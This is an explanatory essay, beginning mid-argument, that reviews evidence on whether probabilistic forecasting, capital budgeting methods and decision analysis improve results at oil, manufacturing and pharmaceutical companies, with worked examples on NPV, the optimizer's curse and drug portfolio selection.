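However, their method probably exaggerates the overconfidence. They calculated a range for four years of production by fitting a distribution to each year's forecast and adding the variances, which treats the years as independent. But a field with a poor reservoir is likely to produce less than forecast year after year. If the operators expected that, their real four-year ranges were wider than the ones in the test. The early guidelines also didn't specify what probabilities the low and high figures should represent, so some operators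 may have meant a narrower range than P10 to P90.

Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, avoided the problem of adding up yearly forecasts by using the operators' own cumulative forecasts for 71 fields. After four years, the share of fields below P10 was closer to 40% than to 60%, which is better than in the earlier study but still about four times the expected 10%. Average production in the second to fifth years was 75% to 85% of the mean forecast. For 12 fields, they also compared the forecasts sent to the government with the companies' internal plans and found them almost identical.

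The problem extends beyond Norway. According to *Production Forecasting Optimism*, a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace found that nearly 150 major projects delivered 75% of their forecast production overall. Errors of this size can change decisions. If a company spends $800 million on a field it expects to bring in $1 billion, a 20% shortfall wipes out the profit.

These forecasts were poorly calibrated, but it is less clear how far the probabilistic tools are to blame. A bad forecast is weak evidence against the tools if the company barely used them. Bratvold and colleagues suspect that many operators started from a single central figure and did not model the uncertainty consistently. Macmillan's interviews fit this suspicion, since only one of her 20 companies made even partial use of simulation to estimate the reserves of producing fields.

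Companies adopted better tools, but these don't seem to have been enough to improve forecasts. Statoil, which operated more Norwegian fields than any other company, came to require a thorough uncertainty analysis before every investment decision. The number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew more than sevenfold between 1995 and 2017. Yet the smoothed average shortfall was about 51% for fields approved in 1996, disappeared by 2008 and was back at 51% in 2017. The 2017 figure is shaky because the newest fields had produced for only a year or two, but the share of fields that landed inside the forecast range didn't improve over the period either.

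Incentives may explain part of the failure. Forecasts were more optimistic in the years after low oil prices, when a project needs higher production to look profitable. Bratvold and colleagues take this as a sign that some forecasters inflated their figures to win approval. The optimizer's curse probably contributes too, since companies approve the projects with the most attractive forecasts. More detailed simulation does not correct for inflated figures or for the optimizer's curse.

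Nesvold and Bratvold's models could not predict which forecasts would be biased from 16 characteristics of the fields, including size, reservoir complexity and the number of appraisal wells, although companies often blame a particular field's geology. The researchers also built a simple reference class forecast, which predicts a new field's production from the record of past fields. It used production curves from abandoned fields and no expert knowledge of the new one, and it was more accurate than the operators' own forecasts. Their 2022 paper, *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, examines whether companies can use past errors to correct new forecasts.

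These records cover only fields that companies had already found and decided to develop, so they don't show how well geologists had estimated the chance of finding oil. But they do show that companies can use a technique badly. A company that routinely ran simulations would have received full marks for this on Macmillan's score, even if most of its ranges had missed the true figure.

The reference class forecast comes closer than any of the company correlations to a test of what the operators' modeling added, because it covers the same fields and takes little work. It was more accurate than the operators' forecasts, but it is not known whether companies that relied on it would have approved different fields or earned more from them.

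## Capital budgeting methods and company performance

Capital budgeting is the process companies use to choose long-term investments such as factories, ships and new product lines. Finance textbooks broadly agree on which methods are best, and since the 1960s researchers have tested whether companies that use those methods earn more. Most of these studies found no sign that they do.

### Simple and sophisticated methods

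Researchers usually call a method sophisticated if it takes account of risk and of when money arrives, and naive if it doesn't. The two most common naive methods are the payback period, which is the time a project takes to earn back its cost, and the accounting rate of return, which is the average yearly profit after depreciation divided by the amount invested. The sophisticated method that textbooks prefer is net present value (NPV):

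NPV = −cost + c₁/(1 + r) + c₂/(1 + r)² + …

Here c₁ and c₂ are the cash the project pays in its first and second years, and r is the discount rate, the return investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. If the payments are uncertain, the analyst uses their expected values, so NPV extends expected value to money that arrives at different times. The internal rate of return (IRR) is the value of r at which NPV is zero. Formal risk analysis, such as Monte Carlo simulation, also counts as sophisticated.

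Each project in this table costs $10 million. Amounts are in millions, and the discount rate is 10%.

| Project | Cash received | Payback | Accounting return | NPV | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 a year for two years | 1.7 years | 10% | 0.4 | 13.1% |
| B | 4 a year for four years | 2.5 years | 15% | 2.7 | 21.9% |
| C | 16 in the fourth year | 4 years | 15% | 0.9 | 12.5% |

A company that can afford only one project and selects it by payback will choose A. The company then gives up 2.3 in value compared with B, because payback doesn't count anything a project earns after recovering its cost. B and C have the same accounting return, although C pays nothing until the fourth year.

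The two sophisticated methods also rank projects A and C differently, with IRR favoring A and NPV favoring C. Project A earns a higher rate, but only for two years. NPV is the better guide here because it measures how much value each project adds. Yet *Capital budgeting practices in South Africa* (Correia, 2012) reports that when Du Toit and Pienaar asked South African companies about a hypothetical choice of this kind, 64% picked the project with the higher IRR.

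### Comparing companies

People who use the sophisticated methods tend to like them. Klammer and Walker (1984), in *The Continuing Increase in the Use of Sophisticated Capital Budgeting Techniques*, report that satisfaction rose substantially as use spread between 1960 and 1980. In Richard Pike's surveys of 100 large British firms, finance executives also said they believed the methods had helped. But only an experiment can properly test whether they did.

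In a 1973 article, Thomas Klammer compared American companies' operating returns with their use of discounting, formal risk analysis and other capital budgeting techniques. He found no consistent association, and suggested that marketing, product development, recruitment and labor relations might matter more to profits.

Axelsson, Jakovicka and Kheddache (2002) review this research in *Capital Budgeting Sophistication and Performance*, a thesis from Gothenburg, and add a study of Swedish companies. The earliest work they discuss is Christy (1966). Kim (1982) and Pike (1984) then widened the definition of sophistication to include how companies search for projects and check on them afterwards. Farragher, Kleiman and Sahu (2001) added strategic planning and implementation to the definition in *The Association Between the Use of Sophisticated Capital Budgeting Practices and Corporate Performance*.

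| Study | Country | Measure of performance | Association with sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christy | United States | Earnings per share | Not significant |
| Klammer | United States | Operating return on assets | No consistent association |
| Kim | United States | Operating cash flow on assets | Positive, significant |
| Pike | Britain | Profit on capital employed | Negative, significant |
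| Farragher and colleagues | United States | Operating cash flow on assets | Negative, not significant |
| Axelsson and colleagues | Sweden | Operating profit on assets | Negative, significant in two years of five |

Kim's positive result is the exception. According to the Gothenburg thesis, sophistication was the only explanatory variable in his regression. If so, he could not separate the effect of the methods from that of company size, a problem that also weakens Macmillan's oil study. Kim's broad definition of sophistication doesn't seem to explain his result, because Pike and Farragher's team both used even broader ones.

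Other studies also give mixed results. Correia cites a 1986 study by Andrews and Butler in which sophisticated South African companies were more profitable and grew faster. He also describes a 1995 study in which Coltman surveyed 37 listed companies and compared the share returns of those that used discounting more than 75% of the time with the returns of the rest. The heavy users did worse over the whole period but much better in the last two years. In *Financial Criteria, Capital Budgeting Techniques, And Risk Analysis Of Manufacturing Firms*, Chadwell-Hatfield, Goitein and colleagues compared 118 American manufacturers and found mixed support for the textbook view.

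The negative association in the Swedish results is hard to interpret. Axelsson and colleagues asked academics to rate the sophistication of each technique from 1 to 5. Ten replied, and their average ratings ranged from 1.4 for payback to 4.0 for NPV. The researchers gave each of 65 companies the rating of the technique it used, then compared the ratings with operating returns from 1997 to 2001, adjusting for industry, size, risk, debt and capital per employee.

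The association was negative in all five years. In 1997, companies that used NPV earned about 5.6 percentage points less on their assets than similar companies that used payback. By 2000 the gap was 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

Poor returns may have led some of these companies to adopt NPV, so the 5.6-point difference does not show that NPV lowered their returns. The information about their methods came from a survey in the summer of 2000, and the researchers assumed that each company had used the same method since 1997. The association was statistically significant only in 1997 and 1998, before the survey. A company that did badly in 1997 and switched to NPV in 1999 would therefore count as a sophisticated company with poor returns.

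### Companies that switched

A stronger design is to follow companies before and after they adopt the methods. Haka, Gordon and Pinches (1985) did this in *Sophisticated Capital Budgeting Selection Techniques and Firm Performance*. They matched companies that had switched from naive to sophisticated techniques with similar companies that still used naive ones. They then compared the two groups' share returns over time, controlling for industry, size and systematic risk (how strongly a company's shares move with the whole market).

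Haka and colleagues allowed for the possibility that investors might learn of a company's switch to the capital budgeting techniques either at once or gradually, as they see what the company builds. They found a short-run gain but no significant long-run improvement, and concluded that adopting the techniques does not by itself produce superior performance.

They also suggested that companies may adopt the techniques because they are in trouble. When money is short, managers have more reason to examine each project closely, and a formal method gives them grounds for refusing requests. The Gothenburg thesis reports that about 60% of the adopters switched while their capital investment was falling, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many other companies were cutting investment at the time. The adopters' share returns are better evidence. According to Correia, these were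 already declining relative to those of the matched companies before the switch.

If a company adopts a new budgeting method when it is doing badly, a before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate the method's effect. Suppose a company usually earns the same return as its competitors, but falls four percentage points behind in a bad year and adopts net present value (NPV). If half the shortfall was bad luck, the company will probably recover two points the next year even if NPV does nothing. It may also close weak plants or replace its managers, and a researcher could wrongly credit NPV with the effects of those changes too.

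Now suppose the company fell behind because a competitor had developed a cheaper technology, and that without NPV its relative return would have fallen another three points. If NPV adds one point, the relative return still falls by two, so NPV appears harmful even though it helped.

A control group can account for a recovery that would have happened anyway only if its firms are under similar stress. Matching on industry, size and risk doesn't ensure that, and the adopters' earlier decline suggests that the two groups differed. The short-run gain could therefore come from the techniques or from such a recovery. For the same reason, the lack of a long-run gain doesn't prove that the techniques were useless.

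Kilian Huber and Laurenz De Rosa of the University of Chicago are assembling much better data for their project *Modern Capital Budgeting and Firm Decisions*, using annual reports to record when large American companies adopted such practices between the 1960s and 2010. They plan to examine the companies' investment decisions, which the method affects more directly than it affects share returns. Stress could bias this study too, because boards and investors pressed for disciplined investment in the 1980s and 1990s and may have pressed hardest on companies that were doing badly.

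### How large an effect should researchers expect?

Even a valuable improvement in project selection may be too small to detect in share returns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion invests $80 million a year, and switching from payback to NPV moves a tenth of that spending to different projects. If each change is as valuable as choosing B over A, the company gains about $1.8 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, a permanent gain of that size is worth $18 million, or 1.8% of the company's value.

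A one-time rise of 1.8% in a company's share value would be an excellent return on the cost of training a few analysts. But if companies' yearly share returns vary around those of their industry with a standard deviation of 25%, a study would need about 3,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Studies of a few dozen companies can rule out very large benefits, but not one this small.

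The spread of these methods has made it even harder to compare companies that use them with companies that don't. Correia reports that the share of surveyed British companies using NPV rose from 32% in 1975 to 99% in 2003, which leaves hardly any non-users. In the 2003 survey, 96% also used payback, and a company may calculate NPV for the record but base its decision on payback. If all competitors choose better projects, competition may pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices, without raising any company's return relative to the others.

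These studies also provide little evidence about full decision analysis. Correia cites a 2002 survey of large American companies in which 85% used NPV, but only 19% used simulation and 8% used decision trees.

### Correct formula, wrong numbers

Companies can also apply the right formula to biased forecasts. As with oil production forecasts, managers may inflate a project's expected cash flows to win approval. Suppose a project costs $10 million and will pay $3 million a year for four years. At a 10% discount rate, its NPV is −$0.5 million, so the company should reject it. If the manager forecasts $3.3 million a year, a 10% exaggeration that headquarters would have trouble spotting, the NPV becomes +$0.5 million and the project wins approval.

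Companies also make errors in choosing discount rates. A project's rate should reflect its own risk, but Correia cites a survey in which 59% of American companies always or almost always used one rate for the whole company. If a company uses 10% everywhere, it will reject a safe project that returns 8.5%, even if investors would require only 7% for that level of risk. It will also accept a risky project that returns 11.5%, even if investors would require 13%. Over time, such a company will invest too little in its safe businesses and too much in its risky ones.

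Many companies also demand a higher return than their investors do. Meier and Tarhan surveyed 127 companies and found that their hurdle rates, the minimum returns they required of projects, exceeded the researchers' estimates of their cost of capital by five percentage points. With a hurdle rate of 15% instead of 10%, the company in the earlier example would reject both A and C, although each is worth more than it costs. The Association for Financial Professionals' *calibrate your hurdle rate with the latest research on cost of capital* describes the association's survey, in which 38% of organizations set the hurdle above their cost of capital to allow for additional risk.

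A high hurdle rate can be a sensible but crude defense against optimistic forecasts. It penalizes managers who forecast honestly as well as those who don't, and it most heavily penalizes projects that pay off late. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% cuts the present value of money due in two years by about 9%, and of money due in ten years by 36%.

Companies are also slow to change their discount rates. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2023) collected these rates from companies' conference calls and found that when the cost of capital changed, companies on average moved their rates in the same direction, but by much less. A company's rate may therefore be reasonable one year and wrong a few years later.

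Inflation is another common source of error. Market interest rates include expected inflation, so a company that discounts at a market rate must include inflation in its cash flows. A company that leaves out annual inflation of 3% undervalues cash due in five years by about 14%. In a 1978 survey of large South African companies that Correia cites, only 14% adjusted their cash flows for inflation, although their discount rates included it. By 1995, 87.5% of companies in another survey made some adjustment, but a 2005 study found that only 28% did it correctly. A survey that records only whether companies use NPV does not detect such errors, and neither does Macmillan's score.

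### Finding projects

Companies can use a ranking method to compare only the projects that someone has proposed. In a South African survey by Hall, 66% of companies said the most important stage of capital budgeting was defining projects and estimating their cash flows, while 26% said it was financial analysis and selection. Correia complains that researchers have nevertheless concentrated on the selection stage.

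The decision on a project may be mostly made before headquarters sees the calculation. In his 1970 case studies of large companies, summarized by Axelsson and colleagues, Joseph Bower described how a project gathers support as managers develop it and a senior manager stakes his reputation on it. Most projects that reach formal evaluation therefore pass. Pike also argued that very profitable companies gain less from careful ranking because many of their projects are clearly worthwhile by any method. Companies with mostly marginal projects have more to gain, but they may also have the lowest returns, which would again make sophisticated methods look less effective than they are.

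Headquarters may not closely follow a ranking of projects when it allocates capital. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey of chief financial officers, found that companies tend to spread capital fairly evenly and that much of the capital budget doesn't need top management's approval. A better ranking would redirect only part of the money in such a company.

### Post-audits

A post-audit compares a completed project's results with the forecasts used to justify it. It can reveal forecasting errors, identify failing projects to abandon, and discourage managers from exaggerating, since they know someone will check their figures. In Coltman's 1995 survey, 87.5% of South African companies said they did post-audits.

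The audits that Correia reviews suggest that the main problem is with revenue forecasts. Soares, Coutinho and Martins found that the sales forecasts of companies in Portugal were mostly too optimistic and often far off, while their operating cost forecasts were more accurate. A company that finds this pattern in its own records can lower its next sales forecasts accordingly, which addresses the error more directly than raising the hurdle rate. But managers who expect the cut may raise their forecasts to offset it.

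It is less clear whether post-audits improve performance. Jensen (2022), in *Capital budgeting and strategic investments*, surveyed Danish companies about how they monitor investments after approving them. Formal monitoring was associated with better financial performance for exploratory investments, which pursue new products or markets. Informal monitoring was associated with better performance for investments that build on what a company already does. Here too, companies that were already successful may have been better able to afford formal reviews.

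Post-audits also usually cover only accepted projects. In a 2007 McKinsey survey, also cited by Correia, executives judged that 19% of the projects accepted in the previous three years should have been rejected, and that 31% of the rejected projects should have been accepted. The second figure is especially uncertain, since companies rarely learn how a rejected project would have done. Correia and his coauthors have recommended auditing rejected projects too.

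## What companies say their decision analysis was worth

A benefit too small to detect in a company's share price can still be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some companies have therefore tried to value decision analysis one project at a time, using the models their analysts built for each decision. The best-known estimate is that decision analysis was worth around a billion dollars to Eastman Kodak, the film and camera maker, over the 1990s.

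### How a company values its own analysis

Suppose a manufacturer intends to launch a new product nationwide. An analysis team adds two alternatives, launching in one region first and licensing the product to another firm. The team estimates a 40% chance of strong demand. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Option | Strong demand (40%) | Weak demand (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| National launch | 100 | −30 | 22 |
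| Regional launch first | 80 | −5 | 29 |
| License | 30 | 10 | 18 |

The company launches in one region first. It calculates the value of the analysis by subtracting the expected value of the option it would otherwise have chosen from that of the option it chose, using the same model for both. The gain is 29 − 22 = 7, or 6.7 after paying 0.3 for the study.

Demand then turns out to be strong, and the company earns 76.

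| Figure | Amount | Did anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of strong demand | 40% | No, the team judged it |
| Expected value of the regional launch | 29 | No, the team calculated it from judgments |
| Expected value of the national launch | 22 | No, the team calculated it from judgments |
| Choice without the analysis | National launch | No, managers reconstructed it |
| Cost of the analysis | 0.3 | Yes |
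| Profit from the regional launch | 76 | Yes |

The profit of 76 is the only observed result, and it is not used in the calculation. According to the model, a national launch would have earned 100 with strong demand, so following the advice left the company 24 worse off. The company still credits the analysis with a gain of 7, which is reasonable if 40% was a sound estimate.

### The Kodak study

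Clemen and Kwit (2001), in *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, used company records to estimate what decision analysis had contributed over the decade. They point out that organizations have trouble documenting this value because a typical decision analysis concerns a one-time choice. Kodak carried out 178 projects in those years, so a total of a billion dollars averages about $5.6 million per project.

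Clemen and Kwit also list three benefits whose dollar value they don't estimate: more careful thought about strategies and alternatives, a better understanding of risk, and the use of systematic principles. The billion-dollar estimate is too low if these benefits improved decisions that nobody formally analyzed, but it already includes them if they mainly helped managers choose better in the 178 projects.

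The study's great strength is that it covers ten years of one company's work, whereas most published accounts describe a single success. However, a higher expected value in a model doesn't show that Kodak earned more, and in the terms Clemen later proposed, it is evidence only that a method is weakly effective.

### DuPont, General Motors and Chevron

A 1971 DuPont handbook on evaluating ventures recommended Monte Carlo simulation, but the company's use of decision analysis grew mostly after 1986. Krumm and Rolle (1992), in *Management and Application of Decision and Risk Analysis in Du Pont*, report that one of the company's businesses used the method to develop a strategy that "enhances value by $175 million". DuPont's teams picked strategies by their expected value to shareholders, so the $175 million is probably a difference between two forecasts, like the 7 in the example.

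General Motors also used decision analysis, but there seems to be no published total for its value comparable to Kodak's. *Perspective on Decision Analysis Applications* (Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner, 2012) cites a 2002 conference talk called "Marketing of DA at GM: Rise and fall". The title suggests that enthusiasm at GM did not last.

Chevron began its decision analysis program in the late 1990s and trained more than 25,000 employees. The citation for an award the company won for its decision making credited this commitment with "contributing to the company's outperforming its peer group" in shareholder returns over both five and ten years, according to INFORMS (2015). The citation puts no dollar value on the contribution. About half of all companies beat their peers over any given period, whatever methods they use, and the five years are part of the ten, so the two results are not independent.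 A company is also more likely to win such an award when it is doing well.

INFORMS's *2013 Edelman Finalist Chevron* gives a much larger figure, nearly $1 billion a year. That figure is for software that finds the most profitable mix of raw materials and products for seven refineries, not for decision analysis in this sense.

### What the totals assume

All estimates of this kind depend on what the company would have chosen without the analysis. The manufacturer's analysis was worth 11 before its cost if the company would otherwise have licensed its product, but nothing if the managers would have started with one region anyway.

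Even the people involved may not know the right baseline, which is what the company would have done without the analysis. Spetzler and colleagues describe a Canadian company that had spent thirty years developing a way to extract oil from deep oil sands. Its engineers repeatedly proposed a demonstration plant with its own refinery on a remote site, and management refused each time. With the lease running out, the two sides agreed to a formal analysis. It favored building the extraction plant and leaving the refining to other firms, and management quickly approved that plan. If the company would eventually have given in to its engineers, the analysis saved it the cost of a bad refinery. If it would have let the lease expire, the analysis was worth the entire expected value of the project. Nobody knows which would have happened, and the two estimates could differ by hundreds of millions of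 dollars.

The totals also assume that the model's values are unbiased. If the true chance of strong demand was 65%, switching from the national to the regional launch lowered the manufacturer's expected value by about 4, but the company's records would still show a gain of 7.

A company that always picks the option with the highest expected value can never record a loss from its analysis, apart from the fee, because no other option in the model has a higher value. Every project therefore adds to the recorded total or leaves it unchanged, even if the analysts choose no better than the managers would have.

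The optimizer's curse could produce an illusory gain of about a billion dollars across 178 projects. Suppose that each project had three equally good options, and that the estimate for each option had an independent error with a standard deviation of $6.6 million. On average, the best-looking option in each project would appear to be worth about $5.6 million more than the baseline, although the true gain would be zero. This is not an estimate of what happened at Kodak, because equally good options with independent errors are the worst case. But errors of a few million dollars per option are not large for investments of the size that big companies analyze.

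Biased inputs can make the problem worse. Bordley (2023), in *Lessons for Decision-Analysis Practice from the Automotive Industry*, notes that people in a large organization have different information and incentives, and calls for more research on the biases that result. A product manager who wants the regional launch can raise its estimated profit, and the inflated figure then counts as value added by the analysis. Spetzler and colleagues, who sell this kind of analysis, claim that companies sometimes miss half to three-quarters of a decision's potential value, but that potential value is also an estimate and could be inflated in the same way.

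A recommendation also has no value until someone carries it out. The people who make a decision are often not the ones who implement it, and Spetzler and colleagues consider the handover between them a frequent cause of lost value. If the sales department expands nationwide before the regional results are in, the company has gone back to its original plan and does not get the calculated gain of 7.

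These cases may not be typical. Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner (2002), in *Summary of Decision Analysis Applications in the Operations Research Literature, 1990−2001*, found 86 articles on applications in 16 journals over 12 years. Kodak alone carried out twice that many projects in ten years. Companies have little reason to publish an analysis that changed nothing, and a program that loses its funding after two years doesn't leave ten years of records to study.

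Missing records cause a similar problem within a company. Suppose a company has enough information to value only 40 of its 100 projects, and those 40 gained an average of 10 each. The total gain is 400 if the other 60 projects gained nothing, and 1,000 if they did as well as the first 40. The true total is likely to be closer to 400 if analysts kept better records of their successes.

### Do the errors matter?

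Jeff Keisler, then president of the Decision Analysis Society, said that decision analysis had "created many billions of dollars of value" through better decisions in business and government (INFORMS, 2014). Defenders of the company estimates can reply that many of the errors cancel out, and that the estimated gains exceed the cost of the analysis by so much that precision hardly matters.

Some errors cancel. If the team overstates the profit of every option by the same amount, the difference between two options doesn't change. Random errors also shrink relative to the total as the number of projects grows. If the estimated gain on each of 178 projects is off by $10 million in a random direction, the total is typically off by about $133 million (10 × √178), which would hardly affect a claim of $1 billion. But errors in the same direction add up across projects, and picking the option that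 looks best produces such errors.

The argument that the analyses were worth more than they cost is stronger. If the average study cost $200,000, Kodak's 178 projects cost about $36 million. Suppose half of the estimated $1 billion benefit was error, managers would have made 40% of the choices anyway, and the company carried out only 70% of the rest. The remaining benefit would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of the estimate, or $210 million, which is about six times the cost.

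These discounts are only illustrative, but they show that the program could have been an excellent investment even if the headline figure was several times too high. This assumes that some of the gain was real. A large total can't establish that, because the calculation would produce a large total even if the analysts had no skill. Better evidence would be a sample of projects in which managers wrote down their intended choice before the analysis began, and someone outside the project estimated the value of both that choice and the one the analysis favored.

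### Kodak's decline

Even if Kodak's decision analysis was worth the full billion dollars, that was a small sum for a company whose sales over the decade came to well over $100 billion. It could not be expected to prevent Kodak's bankruptcy in 2012, when digital photography had largely replaced film.

Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, found that Kodak had forecast as early as 1978 that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s. They interviewed 23 former executives and technologists and studied the company's internal documents. Kodak invested heavily in digital research, hired two outside chief executives with electronics experience, and had the top market share in digital cameras in the mid-2000s.

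Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the failure partly to timing. For years Kodak lost money on digital products that few people wanted yet, while film sales and profits kept growing. Film also had high margins and customers had to keep buying it, and it was unclear whether digital photography would offer anything similar. Kodak also had bad luck when it bought Sterling Drug to diversify. The purchase set off a wave of mergers among competing drug companies, which made it harder for Kodak to benefit from the scale of its research.

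The story does show a limit of adding up the estimated values of separate projects. An analyst comparing two ways to improve a film factory will usually take the future of film as given. If the better plan saves $1 million a year and the factory is expected to run for 20 years, the savings are worth $8.5 million at a 10% discount rate. If demand collapses after ten years, they are worth $6.1 million, 28% less. Every film project would contain the same error, so the errors would not average out across the company. Most of the value remains in this example, but a company can improve dozens of film projects this way without ever considering whether to leave the film business.

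Kodak's bankruptcy doesn't show that decision analysis was useless for strategy either. The company might have failed sooner without it, and perhaps none of its options would have preserved a business of that size.

### Feeling better and deciding better

Users often say that an analysis helped them think more clearly or reach agreement. In INFORMS's *Analysis Placebos* (2009), the consultants Douglas Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson warn against relying on such reports. They compare this perceived benefit to the warmth a freezing mountaineer feels after drinking brandy, which actually makes the body lose heat faster.

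Hubbard and Samuelson's best example is a 2007 experiment on the analytic hierarchy process, a method in which people score options by comparing them two at a time on each criterion. Teams had to select applicants for college admission, and the researchers already knew which choices were best. Teams that used the method chose no better than the others, and some chose worse, but they were more satisfied with the results. Hubbard and Samuelson also cite studies in which gathering more information, or talking to other people, kept raising confidence after it had stopped improving decisions.

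The admissions experiment shows that satisfaction is poor evidence of better choices, but it doesn't directly test decision analysis, because the analytic hierarchy process doesn't require probabilities or expected values. The finding casts more doubt on the benefits Kodak didn't put a dollar value on than on its billion-dollar estimate, which came from models rather than from asking users how they felt. A benefit that users feel can still be real, as when an analysis ends an argument in time for the company to act.

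Hubbard and Samuelson regard several quantitative methods as proven, including training in calibration and breaking an uncertain quantity into parts before estimating it. They also report that in over a hundred NASA missions, Monte Carlo simulations and historical models forecast costs, delays and failures better than project staff who scored risks on a simple scale. Hubbard runs a firm that specializes in such measurement, and the article cites his own book for the NASA result. Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that the more accurate forecasts led NASA to choose better missions.

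### A survey of 1,048 decisions

Other consultants have asked managers how their decisions turned out. In *The case for behavioral strategy*, Lovallo and Sibony (2010) collected reports on 1,048 major business decisions made in the previous five years, such as acquisitions and new products. Sibony was a director at the consulting firm McKinsey, and Lovallo advised it. Managers reported how far they had applied 17 practices to a decision. Eight were about the amount and detail of the analysis, such as building a financial model or testing how sensitive the results were to the assumptions. The other nine were about the process, such as openly discussing major uncertainties or hearing views that contradicted the senior leader's.

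| Factor | Share of explained performance | Difference in return on investment, top quarter vs. bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 53% | 6.9 percentage points |
| Industry and company characteristics | 39% | Not given |
| Analysis | 8% | 5.3 percentage points |

Lovallo and Sibony conclude that process mattered about six times as much as analysis. But the three shares they report add up to 100%, so the shares divide only the part of performance that the statistical model explained. If the model explained a fifth of the differences between decisions, process would account for about a tenth of those differences.

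Across the 673 decisions with data on return on investment, the difference in return was 6.9 points for process and 5.3 points for analysis, a ratio far below six to one. Hardly any decisions with a very strong process had very poor analysis, so the two effects are hard to separate. Because the two figures partly describe the same decisions, a company that improved both could not expect to gain 12.2 points.

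The survey also doesn't show that discussion is better than decision analysis, because decision analysis includes practices from both groups. The survey counted exploring uncertainties as process, and Lovallo and Sibony recommend decision trees for this. The questions about analysis measured its quantity and detail, so a long, badly designed financial model could have scored well.

The most serious weakness, as in Razak's survey of oil companies, is that the same managers described the process and rated the results. A manager whose acquisition succeeded may remember a more open debate than took place. Lovallo and Sibony tried to limit this problem by having managers list several decisions before settling on one, and by leaving the questions about performance until the end. But the managers already knew how the decision had turned out when they began answering. To avoid the problem, researchers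 would have to record the decision process before anyone knew the result.

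## Choosing drug projects: portfolio analysis in pharmaceutical research

As in oil drilling, most attempts to develop a drug fail, and a few successes pay for the rest. A large company runs many such projects at once. In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline spent more than $6 billion on research and had 147 projects between the first human trials and launch, according to *Portfolio Management in New Drug Development* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2014). Portfolio decision analysis applies decision analysis to a set of projects that compete for the same budget.

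### Ranking by value per dollar

Drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, while phases II and III test whether the drug works in larger ones. Ding and colleagues cite estimates that about 20% of projects drop out after phase I and that 80% of the rest fail phase II. Suppose that 60% of the survivors pass phase III, that the phases cost $10 million, $40 million and $200 million, and that an approved drug is worth $2 billion. The chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 9.6%, and in millions of dollars

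Expected value = 0.096 × 2,000 − 10 − 0.8 × 40 − 0.16 × 200 = 118

The company pays for phase III in only 16% of cases, because it stops developing drugs that fail in phase I or II. If it had to pay for all three phases regardless of the results, the project would lose 58 on average. Analysts often use decision trees for such projects because a tree shows each point where the company can stop.

Now suppose the company has $100 million to divide among four projects. Amounts are in millions, and the value of a success is net of later costs.

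| Project | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Cost | Expected value | Expected value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3,000 | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| B | 25% | 800 | 40 | 160 | 4.0 |
| C | 50% | 280 | 30 | 110 | 3.7 |
| D | 40% | 300 | 30 | 90 | 3.0 |

Project A has the largest potential payoff and the largest expected value, but it uses the whole budget and adds only 200. If the company instead funds projects in order of expected value per dollar, it chooses B, C and D, which together add 360 for the same money.

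The rule can miss the best set of projects when projects can't be divided. With a budget of 60, the company would fund B first and have 20 left over, too little for C or D. It would gain 160, but funding C and D instead would have gained it 200.

The ranking is also only as reliable as the estimates. If project A's team persuades the company that the project has a 17% chance of success instead of 10%, A moves to the top of the list and gets the entire budget.

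### SmithKline Beecham

At SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, project leaders pitched their drugs to one level of management after another, each using the analysis that showed the project in the best light, according to an HSTalks lecture on the case. One manager complained that "figures can't lie, but liars can figure", according to R&D Today's summary of a 1998 *Harvard Business Review* article by Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin. The article describes the process that replaced these pitches.

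Under the new process, each team had to draw up four proposals. One continued the project as planned, one asked for more money, one asked for less, and one closed the project but saved as much as possible of what the team had learned. Senior managers approved the four proposals before anyone evaluated them, so they could not later object that the analysts had left one out.

A separate group then analyzed every project in the same way, using decision trees to produce a high and a low value for each. The selection panel debated these values until its members accepted them. Finally, an internal consulting group proposed a portfolio, and the panel could discuss how to divide the money without reopening the debate over each drug's value.

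*Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (Menke, 2013) cites Sharpe's estimate that the process raised the portfolio's expected value by $2.6 billion and cost several million dollars. EVERSANA, which employs one of the consultants involved, says SmithKline Beecham publicly claimed to have added this amount. R&D Today also mentions a projected threefold improvement in return on assets.

Both figures are forecasts. The company and its consultants calculated the $2.6 billion from their own models, as with Kodak's billion dollars. The figure is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because it depends on picking the best-looking of four proposals for each drug. Menke, a consultant in this field, distinguishes expected from realized value and considers it almost impossible to attribute realized value to portfolio management.

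Each team wrote down its existing plan before the analysis, so nobody had to reconstruct it years later, which is an advantage over most estimates of this kind. But the plans don't fully show what the company would have chosen without the analysis, because under the old system it might have given some teams more than they planned for and cut off others.

Menke also compares the share prices of drug companies that follow the best portfolio practices with two stock indexes, and finds that those practices are strongly associated with higher returns. The objections to the correlations among oil companies apply here too, and a consultant looking for examples of good practice may also be drawn to companies that have done well.

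### AstraZeneca's five criteria

AstraZeneca has published something rarer than a forecast, which is how often its drugs succeeded before and after it changed the way it chose them. Between 2005 and 2010 an exceptional number of its drugs passed phase I, only for a disproportionate number to fail in phase II, as Bio-IT World's *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (2014) reports. The company reviewed its small-molecule projects from those years, and in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) its researchers set out five criteria that became known as the five Rs:

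- right target: the drug acts on something that really drives the disease
- right tissue: enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to work
- right safety: the benefits are likely to justify the side effects
- right patient: the company can identify the people most likely to benefit
- right commercial potential: the drug would be worth selling

A sixth factor was the right culture, in which scientists look for the truth about a drug instead of defending it.

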